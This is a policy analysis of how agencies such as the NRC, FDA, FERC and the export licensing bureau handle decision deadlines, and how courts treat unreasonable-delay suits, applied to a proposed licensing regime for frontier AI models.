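In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines (Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). The NRC would have to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running.

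The order closes gaps that the launch rules leave open. The clock starts at "the first required step in the regulatory process", and only "applicant failure" should pause it. The order enforces its deadlines in an unusual way. It directs the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, to cap the fees it can recover, so a late review would cost the agency money. The applicant still wouldn't get a permit, however, and section 6(c) disclaims any right that an applicant could enforce in court.

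The order allowed 18 months for the new rules too, a deadline that passed on 23 November 2026. The NRC had already abandoned that deadline in September, when its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In the meantime, the commission has approved two notable reactor projects, though sources differ considerably on how long each review took.

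A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow applied on 31 March 2025 to build four small reactors in Texas. The NRC's *Long Mott* project page shows that the agency accepted the application on 12 May and sent a review schedule on 10 June. The agency issued the construction permit on 9 November 2026, according to Patel's *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (2026). "We delivered on the 18-month schedule," Nieh said in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

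Counting from acceptance, the 18 months ended on 12 November, and the NRC issued the permit three days before that. Counting from submission, they ended on 30 September and the permit was 40 days late. The order's wording seems to favour counting from submission, since submitting an application is surely a required step. The permit also covers only half of what the order describes, because it allows Dow to build the plant but not to operate it, which will require a separate licence.

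The spread is even wider for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. TerraPower filed in March 2024, after what the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* calls "extensive, years-long preapplication work". The NRC accepted the application that May and authorised the permit in March 2026, about 24 months after filing and 22 after acceptance. Its announcement put the staff's technical review at less than 18 months. But the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* dates acceptance to 14 May 2024 and the final safety document to 1 December 2025, eighteen and a half months later, so the NRC must have been counting a shorter period.

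A developer who took "18 months" to mean that work could start 18 months after filing would have been wrong in both cases, though neither review seems to have been deliberately slow. TerraPower's permit came five months ahead of the NRC's original schedule, though three months behind a revised one. The head of X-energy, which designed the Texas reactors, said their permit had arrived earlier than expected.

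Public hearings can add a further stage that a deadline on staff review alone would not cover. When opponents contested a reactor licence, the NRC used to wait for its staff to finish the technical review before it began the hearing, and hearings often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a new rule under which the review and the hearing run at the same time. Each hearing notice will include a target completion date, and the NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year.

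### How agencies meet a deadline without settling the matter

The easiest way for an agency to avoid a decision deadline is to delay the completeness determination, as officials could have done under S. 5616. The Texas application spent 42 days at that stage. Congress can prevent this tactic by starting the clock on receipt, but reviewers may then have to begin work on an incomplete application. A compromise is to give the agency a short fixed period to object, after which the application counts as complete.

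An agency can also keep the clock from starting by sending an application back. During the 60-day filing period, FDA staff check whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and if they refuse to file it, the 10-month count never begins. The company can ask for a meeting and then insist that the FDA file the application over the agency's objection, but this is unattractive because the reviewers have already told the company that the application is inadequate.

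Once the clock is running, a request for information may stop it. Many of these requests are necessary, since a reviewer can't assess a rocket's flight path if the application omits it. But the agency usually decides both what information it needs and whether the answer is sufficient, so a reviewer who is behind schedule on day 170 can gain several weeks by sending a list of questions.

The FDA's goals limit this better than the launch rules do. The drug clock keeps running while the company answers ordinary questions. A major addition to the file can extend the goal date by three months, but the company at least knows the new date. The reactor order's "applicant failure" test is stricter still, but people could dispute whether a company has failed if it needs two months to answer a question that the rules gave it no reason to expect.

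An agency can meet a deadline without finally resolving the application. The FDA does this with a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent it from approving a drug in its present form. The letter counts as action, so sending it on time meets the FDA's goal. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new clock of two months for small matters and six for larger ones. If a standard application draws such a letter after the full 12 months, the company takes five months to respond and the second review takes six, the drug will have spent 23 months in the system even though the FDA met every goal. These letters are a legitimate response, because they tell the company what is wrong and the fault may be serious, but they make the share of goals met a poor measure of how long approval takes.

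Finally, an agency can meet its deadline by refusing the application. In June 2023 Varda Space Industries launched a capsule without a licence to return it to Earth. The FAA turned down the company's application that September, and the capsule stayed in orbit until Varda obtained a licence the following February. Nobody has shown that the deadline caused the refusal, but the case shows how little a decision can help an applicant. In a 2018 case, New York's environmental regulator feared that a one-year limit would force it to rule on incomplete applications. A federal appeals court answered that the regulator could deny them without prejudice, which leaves the applicant free to apply again.

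A refusal is the safest of these moves for the public because it keeps the product off the market. It also gives the applicant a decision to appeal. But if the only real ground is that time ran out, the applicant doesn't learn what to fix.

### *Allegheny*: an order that did nothing but buy time

Courts have stopped two of the more brazen manoeuvres, both involving the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The first concerned a deemed denial. When FERC approves a gas pipeline, opponents must ask it to reconsider, a step called rehearing, before they can go to court. Under the Natural Gas Act, if FERC does not act on the request within 30 days, they may treat it as denied and sue.

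For years FERC avoided this by issuing a tolling order within the 30 days. The order granted rehearing "for the limited purpose of further consideration" and had no end date. The Congressional Research Service's *For Whom the FERC Tolls* (2020) describes the effect on two Pennsylvania homeowners in the path of the Atlantic Sunrise pipeline. FERC approved the pipeline on 3 February 2017, and within two weeks the developer went to court for their land. The homeowners asked for rehearing and got a tolling order. Construction began in September. FERC denied rehearing in December, and only then could the homeowners challenge the approval itself.

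On 30 June 2020, the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* that FERC could not do this. The Act allows the commission to grant or deny a request, or to modify or revoke the original order, but not to give itself more time. The court said FERC had rewritten the law so that "its failure to act within thirty days means nothing". The homeowners won on that point but lost the case, because the court upheld the pipeline's approval.

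FERC adapted quickly by having its secretary send notices on day 30 stating that rehearing was denied by operation of law and that FERC would consider the matter further (Guidi, Patrizia and DeGrandis 2020). According to JD Supra, FERC staff later explained that this version means a further order changing or setting aside the original decision is coming, while a plainer version means that no such order is coming. Opponents can now sue on day 31 while FERC is still considering the matter, which is roughly the purpose of a deemed denial.

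An AI statute with a deemed denial would provide the same protection only if it were carefully drafted. The court pointed out that Congress had expressly let some other agencies change the consequences of their own inaction. A clause letting the AI regulator extend its deadline "for good cause", with no limit, would in effect authorize tolling orders.

### *Hoopa Valley*: the same application every year

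In the second case, the applicant helped. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a dam needs a water quality certificate from the state before FERC can license it. A state that fails to act within a reasonable period, at most one year after receiving the request, loses its authority to grant or deny the certificate.

PacifiCorp, which owned a series of dams on the Klamath River, asked California and Oregon for certificates in 2006. In a settlement over removing some of the dams, the company and the states agreed to put the reviews on hold. Each year, before the deadline, PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter that withdrew its request and resubmitted the same one, and FERC treated each letter as a new request that restarted the one-year clock. This went on for more than a decade, while PacifiCorp kept operating dams that fell short of modern environmental standards on interim licences that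 it renewed annually.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement, and it challenged FERC and won. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the resubmitted requests "were not new requests at all", so the one-year deadline had passed long ago and both states had lost their authority over the project. The practice extended beyond the Klamath. By FERC's count, 27 of the 43 licence applications before it were waiting for a state certificate, four of them for more than ten years.

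The Supreme Court declined to take the case that December, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*. FERC then repeatedly found that states had lost their authority after asking an applicant to withdraw and resubmit its application, though Troutman Energy Report's *FERC’s Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021) notes that the commission has since allowed for possible exceptions.

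PacifiCorp could wait because its dams were already running. An AI developer with an unreleased model usually can't, so it is unlikely to propose such an arrangement itself, though it might agree to one if an official hinted that the alternative was a refusal. The D.C. Circuit also expressly left open how different a request must be to count as new. The case was easy because PacifiCorp had changed nothing, but the open question would matter for AI developers, who would nearly always have changed something.

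### What would start and restart the clock for a model

Drug companies have had decades to learn what the FDA expects in an application, but an AI regulator would have to decide from scratch what an application must include. Testers would need one fixed version of the model, with a digital fingerprint so that both sides know which files they are discussing. They would also need the safeguards the developer plans to ship, and a copy of the model without them, to see what someone who got past the safeguards could do. They would need to know which tools the model can use, because a system that can browse the web and run code poses different risks from one that can only chat. The developer would add results from its own tests, with enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and a plan for who gets access and how it will watch for misuse.

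An official could check in a day or two that an application contains everything required. Deciding whether the developer's tests are good enough might take a month, and that is the start of the review itself. If a statute starts the clock when an application is "complete", an official can assess the tests as part of the completeness check, before the clock starts.

Changes during the review are harder to handle. A drug's active ingredient stays the same while the FDA studies it, but an AI developer may produce a better checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in training) or rewrite a safeguard in response to testers' findings. OpenAI said it made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government.

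The effect of a mid-review change on the decision clock should probably depend on how the change could affect risk. If every change restarted a 90-day clock, a developer that devised a better filter on day 70 would lose 70 days by installing it, and would be tempted to leave it out until after approval. If no change restarted the clock, a developer could submit a weak checkpoint and swap in a stronger one on day 85. A new filter around an unchanged model might justify a short fixed extension to test the filter. New weights would need a new review unless the developer could show on agreed tests that the model had not become more capable. This distinction is imperfect because developers often make a model safer by training it further, which also changes the weights.

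The regulator gains most from leaving these questions vague, because it can choose whichever reading lets it meet the deadline. Large developers also gain, since a company like OpenAI could send technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, which a start-up with 30 employees probably couldn't do. Companies already selling a strong model benefit whenever a rival's application stalls. Vagueness might occasionally help safety, if testers who found something alarming on day 88 could use it to stop the clock. But an express power to extend the review once, with written reasons, would give them the same time and leave a record of why they took it.

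### A 90-day review that takes seven months

Suppose a statute gives the regulator 90 days to decide after accepting an application, and allows it to stop the clock while it waits for information or tests a change to the model. A developer applies on 1 March, and everyone acts in good faith.

| Date | What happens | Days since submission | Days on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer submits the model | 0 | Not started |
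| 31 March | The regulator finds that two test reports are missing | 30 | Not started |
| 10 April | The developer sends the reports | 40 | Not started |
| 30 April | The regulator accepts the application | 60 | 0 |
| 4 June | The regulator asks for new tests and stops the clock | 95 | 35 |
| 14 July | The developer delivers the results | 135 | 35 |
| 23 August | The developer changes a safeguard, and the regulator stops the clock to test it | 175 | 75 |
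| 16 September | The regulator finishes that test | 199 | 75 |
| 1 October | The regulator decides | 214 | 90 |

The regulator can truthfully report that it met its deadline, even though the review took 124 days longer than the nominal 90. The developer used 50 of those extra days, 10 on the missing reports and 40 on the new tests. The other 74 were spent on two completeness checks and the test of the safeguard.

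Different drafting would change the deadline. If the clock started on submission and the statute capped pauses at 30 days in total, the decision would be due by 29 June, even if the tests were unfinished. If the new safeguard restarted the clock instead of pausing it, with a fresh 90 days from 16 September, the regulator would have until 15 December. It could send a letter of deficiencies by then and still be on time.

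## Suing an agency for unreasonable delay

When an agency misses its deadline and the statute sets no consequence, the applicant has no licence and no refusal that it can appeal. It can only ask a judge to order the agency to decide.

American courts have heard suits over unreasonable delay for decades, but suing is a slow and uncertain way to get an answer from an agency. Judges often tolerate delays of several years and are especially reluctant to help one applicant in a long queue.

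### The duty to decide

Two provisions of the APA support a suit over delay. Section 555(b) requires each agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time". Section 706(1) requires courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Neither sets a specific deadline. Courts normally won't review an agency's work until it is final, but they make an exception for delay, since an agency could otherwise avoid review forever by never finishing.

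Mandamus is older than the APA. Judges call it an extraordinary remedy and reserve it for plain violations of a clear duty. Plaintiffs often ask for mandamus and an APA order in the same suit, and most courts apply much the same test to both.

The Supreme Court limited these suits in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), usually called *SUWA*. An environmental group had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to preserve. The Court ruled unanimously against the group. As the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* explains, a plaintiff has to point to a "discrete agency action" that the law requires the agency to take, so a general duty to look after land isn't enough.

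Deciding a licence application clearly qualifies if the statute requires a decision. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require one, so a developer waiting under the current voluntary review has no claim for delay. Under S. 5616, a court could have ordered officials to finish a developer's review but not to start one. Export licences raise a separate difficulty because Congress has exempted export control from these parts of the APA.

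### Five years without a decision on telephone refunds

Most courts judge unreasonable delay by the test from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had capped AT&T's overall return on interstate and foreign calls at 10%. AT&T's return for 1978 was between 9.89% and 10.22%, depending on the method of calculation, so it was unclear whether the company owed its customers a refund.

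In July 1979 consumer groups asked the FCC to settle the question. The commission collected comments until the end of that year, then took no action for almost five years, though it twice told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation soon. A second dispute, pending for nearly two years, was over whether telephone customers had wrongly paid for part of the $500 million that AT&T's manufacturing arm spent developing new equipment.

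After the groups sued, the FCC promised to decide the first matter by 30 November 1984 and the second by 28 June 1985. The D.C. Circuit accepted the promises and did not issue mandamus, but it kept the case open and required a progress report every 60 days. The judges set out six factors for deciding whether a delay is unreasonable, a test now named after the case, but found that they didn't need to apply them.

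The ruling also held that if a statute sends appeals of an agency's final decisions directly to an appeals court, delay suits must go to that court too. Other delay suits generally start in a district court, and the loser can appeal. An AI statute that sent licensing appeals directly to the D.C. Circuit would therefore spare a delayed developer one round of litigation.

### The TRAC factors and a late AI licence

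The six TRAC factors, in plain terms, are these:

1. A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
2. A timetable in the statute, or another sign of the speed Congress expected, can help to define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than when the matter is economic.
4. The court should consider how speeding up this decision would affect the agency's other priorities.
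5. The court should consider what interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court doesn't have to find that the agency behaved improperly.

Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model without a licence and gives the regulator 90 days to decide on an application. A developer with a finished model submits a complete application, still has no decision after 180 days, and sues.

The developer's best argument is the statutory timetable, since the regulator has taken twice as long as Congress allowed. Under a bill like S. 2938, which sets no deadline for the review, the developer would have to look for indirect evidence of how quickly Congress wanted a decision, and such evidence is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases in which there was evidence that Congress wanted quick decisions on rates. One court ordered the Interstate Commerce Commission to finish an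 eight-year-old case within 60 days. The other let FERC continue after five years.

The regulator would answer that it follows a rule of reason, and courts don't require much of such a rule. In 2024 a federal judge in New York considered the case of Baoming Chen, who had waited nearly two years for an immigration waiver before suing. Tutt, Callahan and colleagues write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Chen's later request for Supreme Court review, that the judge was satisfied by the government's statement that it generally handles applications in the order they arrive. An AI regulator with a published sequence of tests would probably satisfy a court too, but one that improvised for each company, as officials did in June and July 2026, would have more trouble.

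The delay harms the developer's commercial interests, because it is losing sales of a product that ages quickly. Judges consider commercial losses but don't give them much weight, and the court that excused FERC's five-year delay stressed that the case involved only an economic interest. The developer doesn't need to prove bad faith, though evidence of unequal treatment would help. If a rival applied later and got its licence first, the regulator would need to explain why.

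#### Health and welfare

The health factor is the hardest to apply to AI. It comes from cases in which delay left people exposed to a hazard. In one case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had spent three years on a standard to protect workers from ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to propose a rule within 30 days and said it expected a final rule within about a year.

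When a developer needs a licence before releasing a model, a faster decision exposes the public to the model's risks sooner. If the model can help people attack hospitals' computer systems, delay keeps it from them, and concern for health and welfare favours giving the regulator more time. This argument is strong while testers are investigating a specific danger. It is much weaker if the application is sitting unopened, because nobody is learning anything about the model and the tests will take just as long once they begin.

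The developer could reply that delay also causes deaths, since the same model might find flaws in those hospitals' systems before attackers do, or speed up medical research. A judge would then have to compare two speculative harms without the test results that would help settle the matter. Most judges would probably leave that comparison to the regulator.

If a law allows release during the review, as S. 5616 apparently did, the public is exposed before officials decide. The health factor would then favour an early decision. The likely plaintiff would be a safety group rather than the developer, though the group would have to show that the delay injured its members.

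### Line-jumping

The remaining factor is the agency's other priorities, which have led courts to reject some otherwise strong claims. Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, had 23 applications pending at the FDA, which had missed its 180-day statutory deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the company asked the D.C. Circuit to order prompt decisions.

The judges agreed that the FDA had broken the law. They rejected the agency's argument that the deadline was only a kind of policy recommendation, according to Citeline's *Barr's Attempt to Force Faster ANDA Reviews Denied by Appellate Court*. But they still refused to enforce the deadline, because an order in Barr's favour would have pushed back competitors waiting in the same queue without getting any more drugs reviewed.

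Line-jumping occurs when a court orders an agency to move one applicant ahead of others in a queue, which does not shorten the queue. Suppose three models arrive together and one team of testers needs 60 days for each. The developers wait 60, 120 and 180 days, a total of 360. If a court moves the last model to the front, its developer waits 60 days and the other two wait 120 and 180, so the total is still 360.

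The judges in *Barr* thought it was up to the agency and Congress to fix a shortage of reviewers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Plea on Generic Drugs* reported. That is sensible as far as it goes, since a court can't hire anyone. But it lets Congress promise applicants a decision in 180 days, fund too few reviewers to meet that deadline, and leave the applicants with no remedy. An AI regulator could easily end up with too few reviewers as well, since CAISI already appears underfunded.

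The D.C. Circuit went further in *Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, Inc. v. Norton* (2003). The Mashpee, about 1,500 people on Cape Cod, wanted federal recognition as a tribe. They petitioned in 1990 and took four and a half years to answer a request for more information. In January 1996 the Bureau of Indian Affairs put their petition on its list of those ready for consideration. Five years later it was still third in line. The bureau had fewer than 11 people evaluating petitions, and government auditors estimated that clearing the backlog could take 15 years.

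A district judge ordered a decision within a year. The D.C. Circuit set that order aside in August 2003 because the judge had disregarded the bureau's limited resources and the other petitioners. It sent the case back to be reconsidered, more than two years after the Mashpee had sued. The court also declined to set a number of months or years after which a delay becomes unlawful. Whether a delay is unlawful depends largely on how complex the task is, how significant and permanent the outcome would be, and what resources the agency has.

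All three considerations would help an AI regulator. Testing a frontier model is difficult, and releasing an open one is permanent because nobody can recall it after people have downloaded it. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for more time with open models than with closed ones, which the developer can switch off.

Line-jumping might be less of an obstacle in AI than in generic drugs because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the regulator has a single application, an order to decide delays no other applicant. The regulator might say that its testers are busy with incidents or with models already on sale, but it would have to show that this work was more urgent. But if two or three rivals are waiting, a court order would give one a head start over the others, and judges will be even more reluctant to do that.

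### A court that enforces fixed deadlines

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, New Mexico and four other states, takes a stricter view of fixed deadlines. *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) was about the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. The Interior Department had to designate its critical habitat by 1 March 1995. Environmental groups sued in April 1997, and the department still hadn't decided more than three and a half years after the deadline.

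Under the APA, a court "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld, and the judges in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* held that "shall" is mandatory, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case. An agency that misses a fixed statutory deadline has unlawfully withheld its decision, so the court must order one. On this reading, judges weigh an agency's reasons only when Congress set no firm date and the plaintiff claims the agency has "unreasonably delayed".

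Barr would have won under that rule. The Congressional Research Service found that courts are split on the question. A developer can usually sue in Washington, D.C., or where it is headquartered, which for most frontier developers is California. Neither is in the Tenth Circuit, so a developer couldn't count on that circuit's rule unless Congress wrote it into the licensing statute.

A drawback of the strict rule is that an agency facing several such orders has to work first on whatever courts have ordered. If a regulator were under court order to decide on a routine model, it might have to move people to it from a model that had alarmed its testers.

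### Delays the courts would not excuse

Courts do eventually rule against long delays when an agency can't attribute them to a queue. In November 1997, environmental groups asked FERC to consult the government's fisheries service about the effect of three Snake River dams on salmon. They asked for an answer within 30 days and said they would treat silence as a refusal, in effect trying to create their own deemed denial.

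The attempt failed. FERC said there was no order to reconsider, and in 1999 another appeals court held that inaction by itself couldn't count as an order rejecting the request. A private party can't treat an agency's silence as a refusal unless a statute makes it one.

The groups kept writing to FERC and finally sought mandamus. When the D.C. Circuit decided *In re American Rivers and Idaho Rivers United* (2004), FERC had gone more than six years without answering. The court called the delay egregious and gave FERC 45 days to respond. FERC had not claimed a shortage of staff or more urgent work, and it apparently handled similar petitions much faster. The court wrote that a reasonable time is typically "weeks or months, not years". Lawyers for a delayed AI developer would certainly quote that line, but the court wrote it about a six-year delay and cited no delay shorter than three years as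 unreasonable.

The D.C. Circuit issued a stronger order in *In re Core Communications, Inc.* (2008). In 2002 the court had rejected the FCC's legal basis for rules on what telephone companies pay each other for calls to internet providers, but it left the rules in place while the FCC looked for a better justification. Core, a small telephone company hurt by the rules, asked for mandamus in June 2004. The FCC replied that its staff had just finished a draft order, and after several months of progress reports the court denied the request. The FCC did not go on to issue the order.

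Core tried again in October 2007. This time the D.C. Circuit gave the FCC until 5 November 2008, six months after the oral argument, and said the rules would lapse the next day if the FCC missed the date. The judges had unusual reasons to be firm, since the FCC was ignoring the court's earlier ruling, and they had existing rules to strike down. A developer waiting for a licence has no such rule to challenge. The equivalent threat would be to grant the licence by court order, which judges won't do.

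| Delayed decision | Who sued | Length of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone refunds (1984) | Consumer groups | Almost 5 years; nearly 2 years | No order, but progress reports every 60 days |
| Generic drug approvals (1991) | The applicant | Past a 180-day statutory deadline | Order refused |
| Silvery minnow habitat (1999) | Environmental groups | Over 3½ years past a statutory deadline | Court must order a decision |
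| Tribal recognition (2003) | The applicant | 5 years on the ready list | One-year order set aside; case sent back |
| Salmon petition (2004) | Environmental groups | More than 6 years | Answer due in 45 days |
| Basis for internet call rules (2008) | A company the rules hurt | 6 years | Explanation due in about 4 months, or the rules lapse |
| Immigration waiver (2024) | The applicant | Nearly 2 years when the applicant sued | Suit dismissed |

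The plaintiffs who won orders all objected to something the agency had allowed to continue, such as the operation of the dams or the FCC's pricing rules. None of the three applicants waiting for permission got an order that lasted. These are leading cases rather than a representative sample. But the pattern makes sense, because an applicant usually has others like it in the queue, while a group that objects to one set of dams may be the only party asking for that decision. The Congressional Research Service describes two more unsuccessful applicants, a city that had waited four and a half years for approval of a water pipeline and an immigrant who had waited ten years for permanent residence.

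### A decision, not a licence

A court can set a date for an agency's decision but can't dictate what the agency decides, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *SUWA*. The judges in the salmon case likewise said they were not concerned with what answer FERC might give.

A regulator ordered to decide within 45 days can therefore comply by refusing the license. If its tests are unfinished, refusal may be the responsible choice. It could perhaps also comply by issuing something like the FDA's complete response letter. The developer could challenge a refusal in a second lawsuit, where the court would ask whether the regulator had acted reasonably on the evidence. Even if the developer also won this case, the court would usually order the regulator to reconsider.

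Perhaps more often, the agency acts before the court rules. Chen, for example, applied for his waiver in April 2021 and sued in February 2023. The judge dismissed the suit as premature in June 2024. Chen appealed on Friday 2 August, and the government approved his application the following Monday. The appeals court then held that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide, and had the lower court's ruling set aside.

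Tutt and colleagues see this as a strategy in which an agency can delay for years, defend itself in the district court, and then act as soon as an appeal threatens to create a precedent. The timing in Chen's case suggests, but doesn't prove, that the appeal caused the approval. For an applicant, a suit that looks hopeless on the law may still prompt the agency to act. In *TRAC*, the FCC gave firm dates only after the consumer groups had gone to court.

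A frontier developer might be better able than Chen to keep its case from being dismissed as moot. Courts will sometimes decide a moot dispute if the same plaintiff is likely to face the same treatment again and each episode ends too quickly for a court to review it. Chen couldn't use this exception because he had no other application pending and no likely need for one. A developer with another model due in a few months could plausibly claim to expect the same delay again. A win would come too late to help the first model but might get the next one reviewed faster.

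### Lawsuits and release schedules

Even the successful suits took far longer than the gap between model releases. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public release of GPT-5.6. Core waited more than eight months for an order on its second petition, enough time for four more releases at that pace, and the FCC then had until November to comply. Chen spent 470 days in the district court alone. The environmental groups in the minnow case waited over 20 months after filing suit for the appeals court's first opinion, in December 1998.

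These figures leave out the time before the suit. In *TRAC* the D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier opinion that a reasonable time for setting telephone rates could run to months, "occasionally a year or two". If a developer sued on day 91 of a 90-day review, a court would very likely find the suit premature. If the developer waited until the delay looked unreasonable by the standards of these cases, it would no longer want to sell the model. It might well have withdrawn the application by then in favour of a newer model, and the withdrawal would make the case moot.

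Courts can act quickly when a right is about to expire. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard a case brought by applicants for diversity visas, which the government awards by lottery and which expire by law when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. The State Department had failed to process some of their applications and had refused others under a presidential proclamation. Before final judgment, the court ordered the department to make good-faith efforts to process certain applications by that date. The department decided nearly all of them in time, and at least 61 people got visas.

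A developer would want the same kind of preliminary order, and seeking one is probably its most promising route. It could argue that a frontier model also has an expiry date, after which a licence is worth very little. But Congress set the date for the visas, while a model loses value gradually, at a rate that depends on what competitors release. The visa applicants also stood to lose their chance altogether, whereas a developer can still sell a late model for less money and apply again with the next one.

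In AI licensing, a preliminary order may also cut safety testing short. Visa officers can process a file faster by working longer hours, but some safety tests take a fixed amount of time however many people are available. An order requiring the agency to explain within ten days what remains to be done, and by when, would be easier to get and would do less harm.

### Proposals to replace the factors

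Few people defend the TRAC factors as they stand. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, argue that judges have confused mandamus, which has its own history and a high threshold, with the separate claim created by the APA, which has a different standard and different remedies. They say this confusion has made APA claims harder to win than Congress intended. They expect the problem to grow because the Trump administration has been cutting federal staff without cutting the number of decisions the law requires.

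They would replace the factors with a more structured analysis of how the agency operates, what deadlines Congress set, and how the delay affects the people it regulates. They also want to respect the executive branch's limited resources, so an understaffed AI regulator could still cite its workload to explain a delay. Rulings would be more predictable than they are now, when a court can rest its decision on whichever factor it finds most persuasive.

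Tutt and colleagues ask for a bigger change. Their petition to the Supreme Court, No. 25-957, says that the factors have made section 706(1) largely a dead letter, and it attacks them on three grounds:

- *TRAC* asks whether a delay is "egregious", a word from the law of mandamus. The APA says "unreasonably delayed", which is a much lower bar.
- Courts measure an agency against its own usual pace, so an agency that is slow with everyone can call its slowness normal.
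- Courts accept competing priorities as an excuse even when those priorities are just other late applications. The more an agency delays in general, the harder it is to prove that any one delay is unlawful.

The textual argument is strong. The original 1946 wording required agencies to proceed "with reasonable dispatch", with due regard for the convenience and necessity of the parties. It did not mention the agency's convenience. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, has already said that the APA does not incorporate mandamus.

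The argument against considering competing priorities is less convincing. To show what "unreasonable" meant when Congress passed the APA, the petition quotes a treatise that defines it as more than is fair and proper "under the circumstances". Having too few staff for the workload is surely one of those circumstances. Tutt and colleagues partly concede the point when they say that judges could consider the effect on third parties later, when choosing a remedy. A court could then declare that the regulator had broken the law and still decline to move the developer up the queue. The declaration wouldn't get the model released, though it might embarrass Congress into providing more money.

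In Sauer's *Waiver* (2026), a one-page letter dated 9 March, the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court asked for a response. The justices almost never take a case without hearing from the other side, so a waiver usually means the government thinks a petition has little chance. Lower courts will keep using the factors until the Supreme Court or Congress replaces them.

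Gavoor and Platt use the naturalisation statute as a case study of how legislators can improve on the general rules on unreasonable delay. If officials haven't decided a citizenship application within 120 days of the interview, the applicant can go to a district court, which may decide the application itself or send it back with instructions. A judge can reasonably decide whether someone meets the conditions for citizenship. But deciding whether a model is safe to release would require testers and secure computers that no court has, so an AI statute would have to rely on courts sending the application back with a deadline for the decision.

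## How export control and free speech law change the rules on delay

The Commerce Department used export control law to require a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Congress has exempted export licensing from the APA's rules on delay, so an exporter stuck in a slow review has even fewer options than the applicants who sued under the TRAC factors. But if releasing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment may require a licensing system to have a short, fixed deadline.

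### The export exemption

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the applications. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Act from most of the APA, including both provisions that support a suit over delay. The exemption also removes the usual duty to publish proposed rules and take comments.

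Exporters used to have more protection against delay. The 1979 statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for processing export license applications; other inquiries* (2010), let an applicant petition the Secretary of Commerce over a missed deadline and, if nothing changed within 20 days, ask a district court to enforce the timetable. Many exports to allied countries also had a form of deemed approval. The licence took effect 15 working days after filing unless the department refused it or asked for more time, which could extend the deadline by only another 15 working days.

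Daedalus Enterprises, a maker of airborne infrared scanners, used the right to sue after agreeing to sell a scanner to Romania. The Act then allowed 180 days for a decision, or 240 if allied governments had to review the sale, but Daedalus had waited about 29 months. The government argued that the delay was understandable because the sale raised foreign policy and national security questions. Judge Parker (1983), in *Daedalus Enterprises, Inc. v. Baldrige*, replied that the APA's standard for reasonable delay was irrelevant because Congress had set a detailed schedule. The judge could enforce that schedule without deciding whether Romania should get the scanner.

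Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 and did not carry over the right to sue.

### Where the 90 days come from

BIS still has a deadline, in its own regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*, it must resolve each application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days. The number is the sum of the time allowed for each step if the agencies disagree all the way up:

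| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The other agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of an interagency committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| A more senior committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| A cabinet-level board votes | 11 | 85 |
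| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |
| The President decides | No limit | No limit |

If an agency gives no recommendation within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. This rule applies only between government departments, so an applicant does not automatically get a license if BIS itself fails to respond.

The clock starts when BIS registers the application in its computer system, but several kinds of delay don't count towards the deadline. These include checks on the foreign buyer, consultations with other governments, 30-day notices to Congress for some exports, and time spent waiting for information from the applicant. After warning that it intends to refuse a licence, BIS can also stop the clock while it negotiates changes with the applicant. Much of an AI review could fall under this negotiation exception, because a developer and its testers may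 spend weeks settling what safeguards the model needs. If BIS returns an application as deficient, the resubmitted version counts as new.

### How long export licences take

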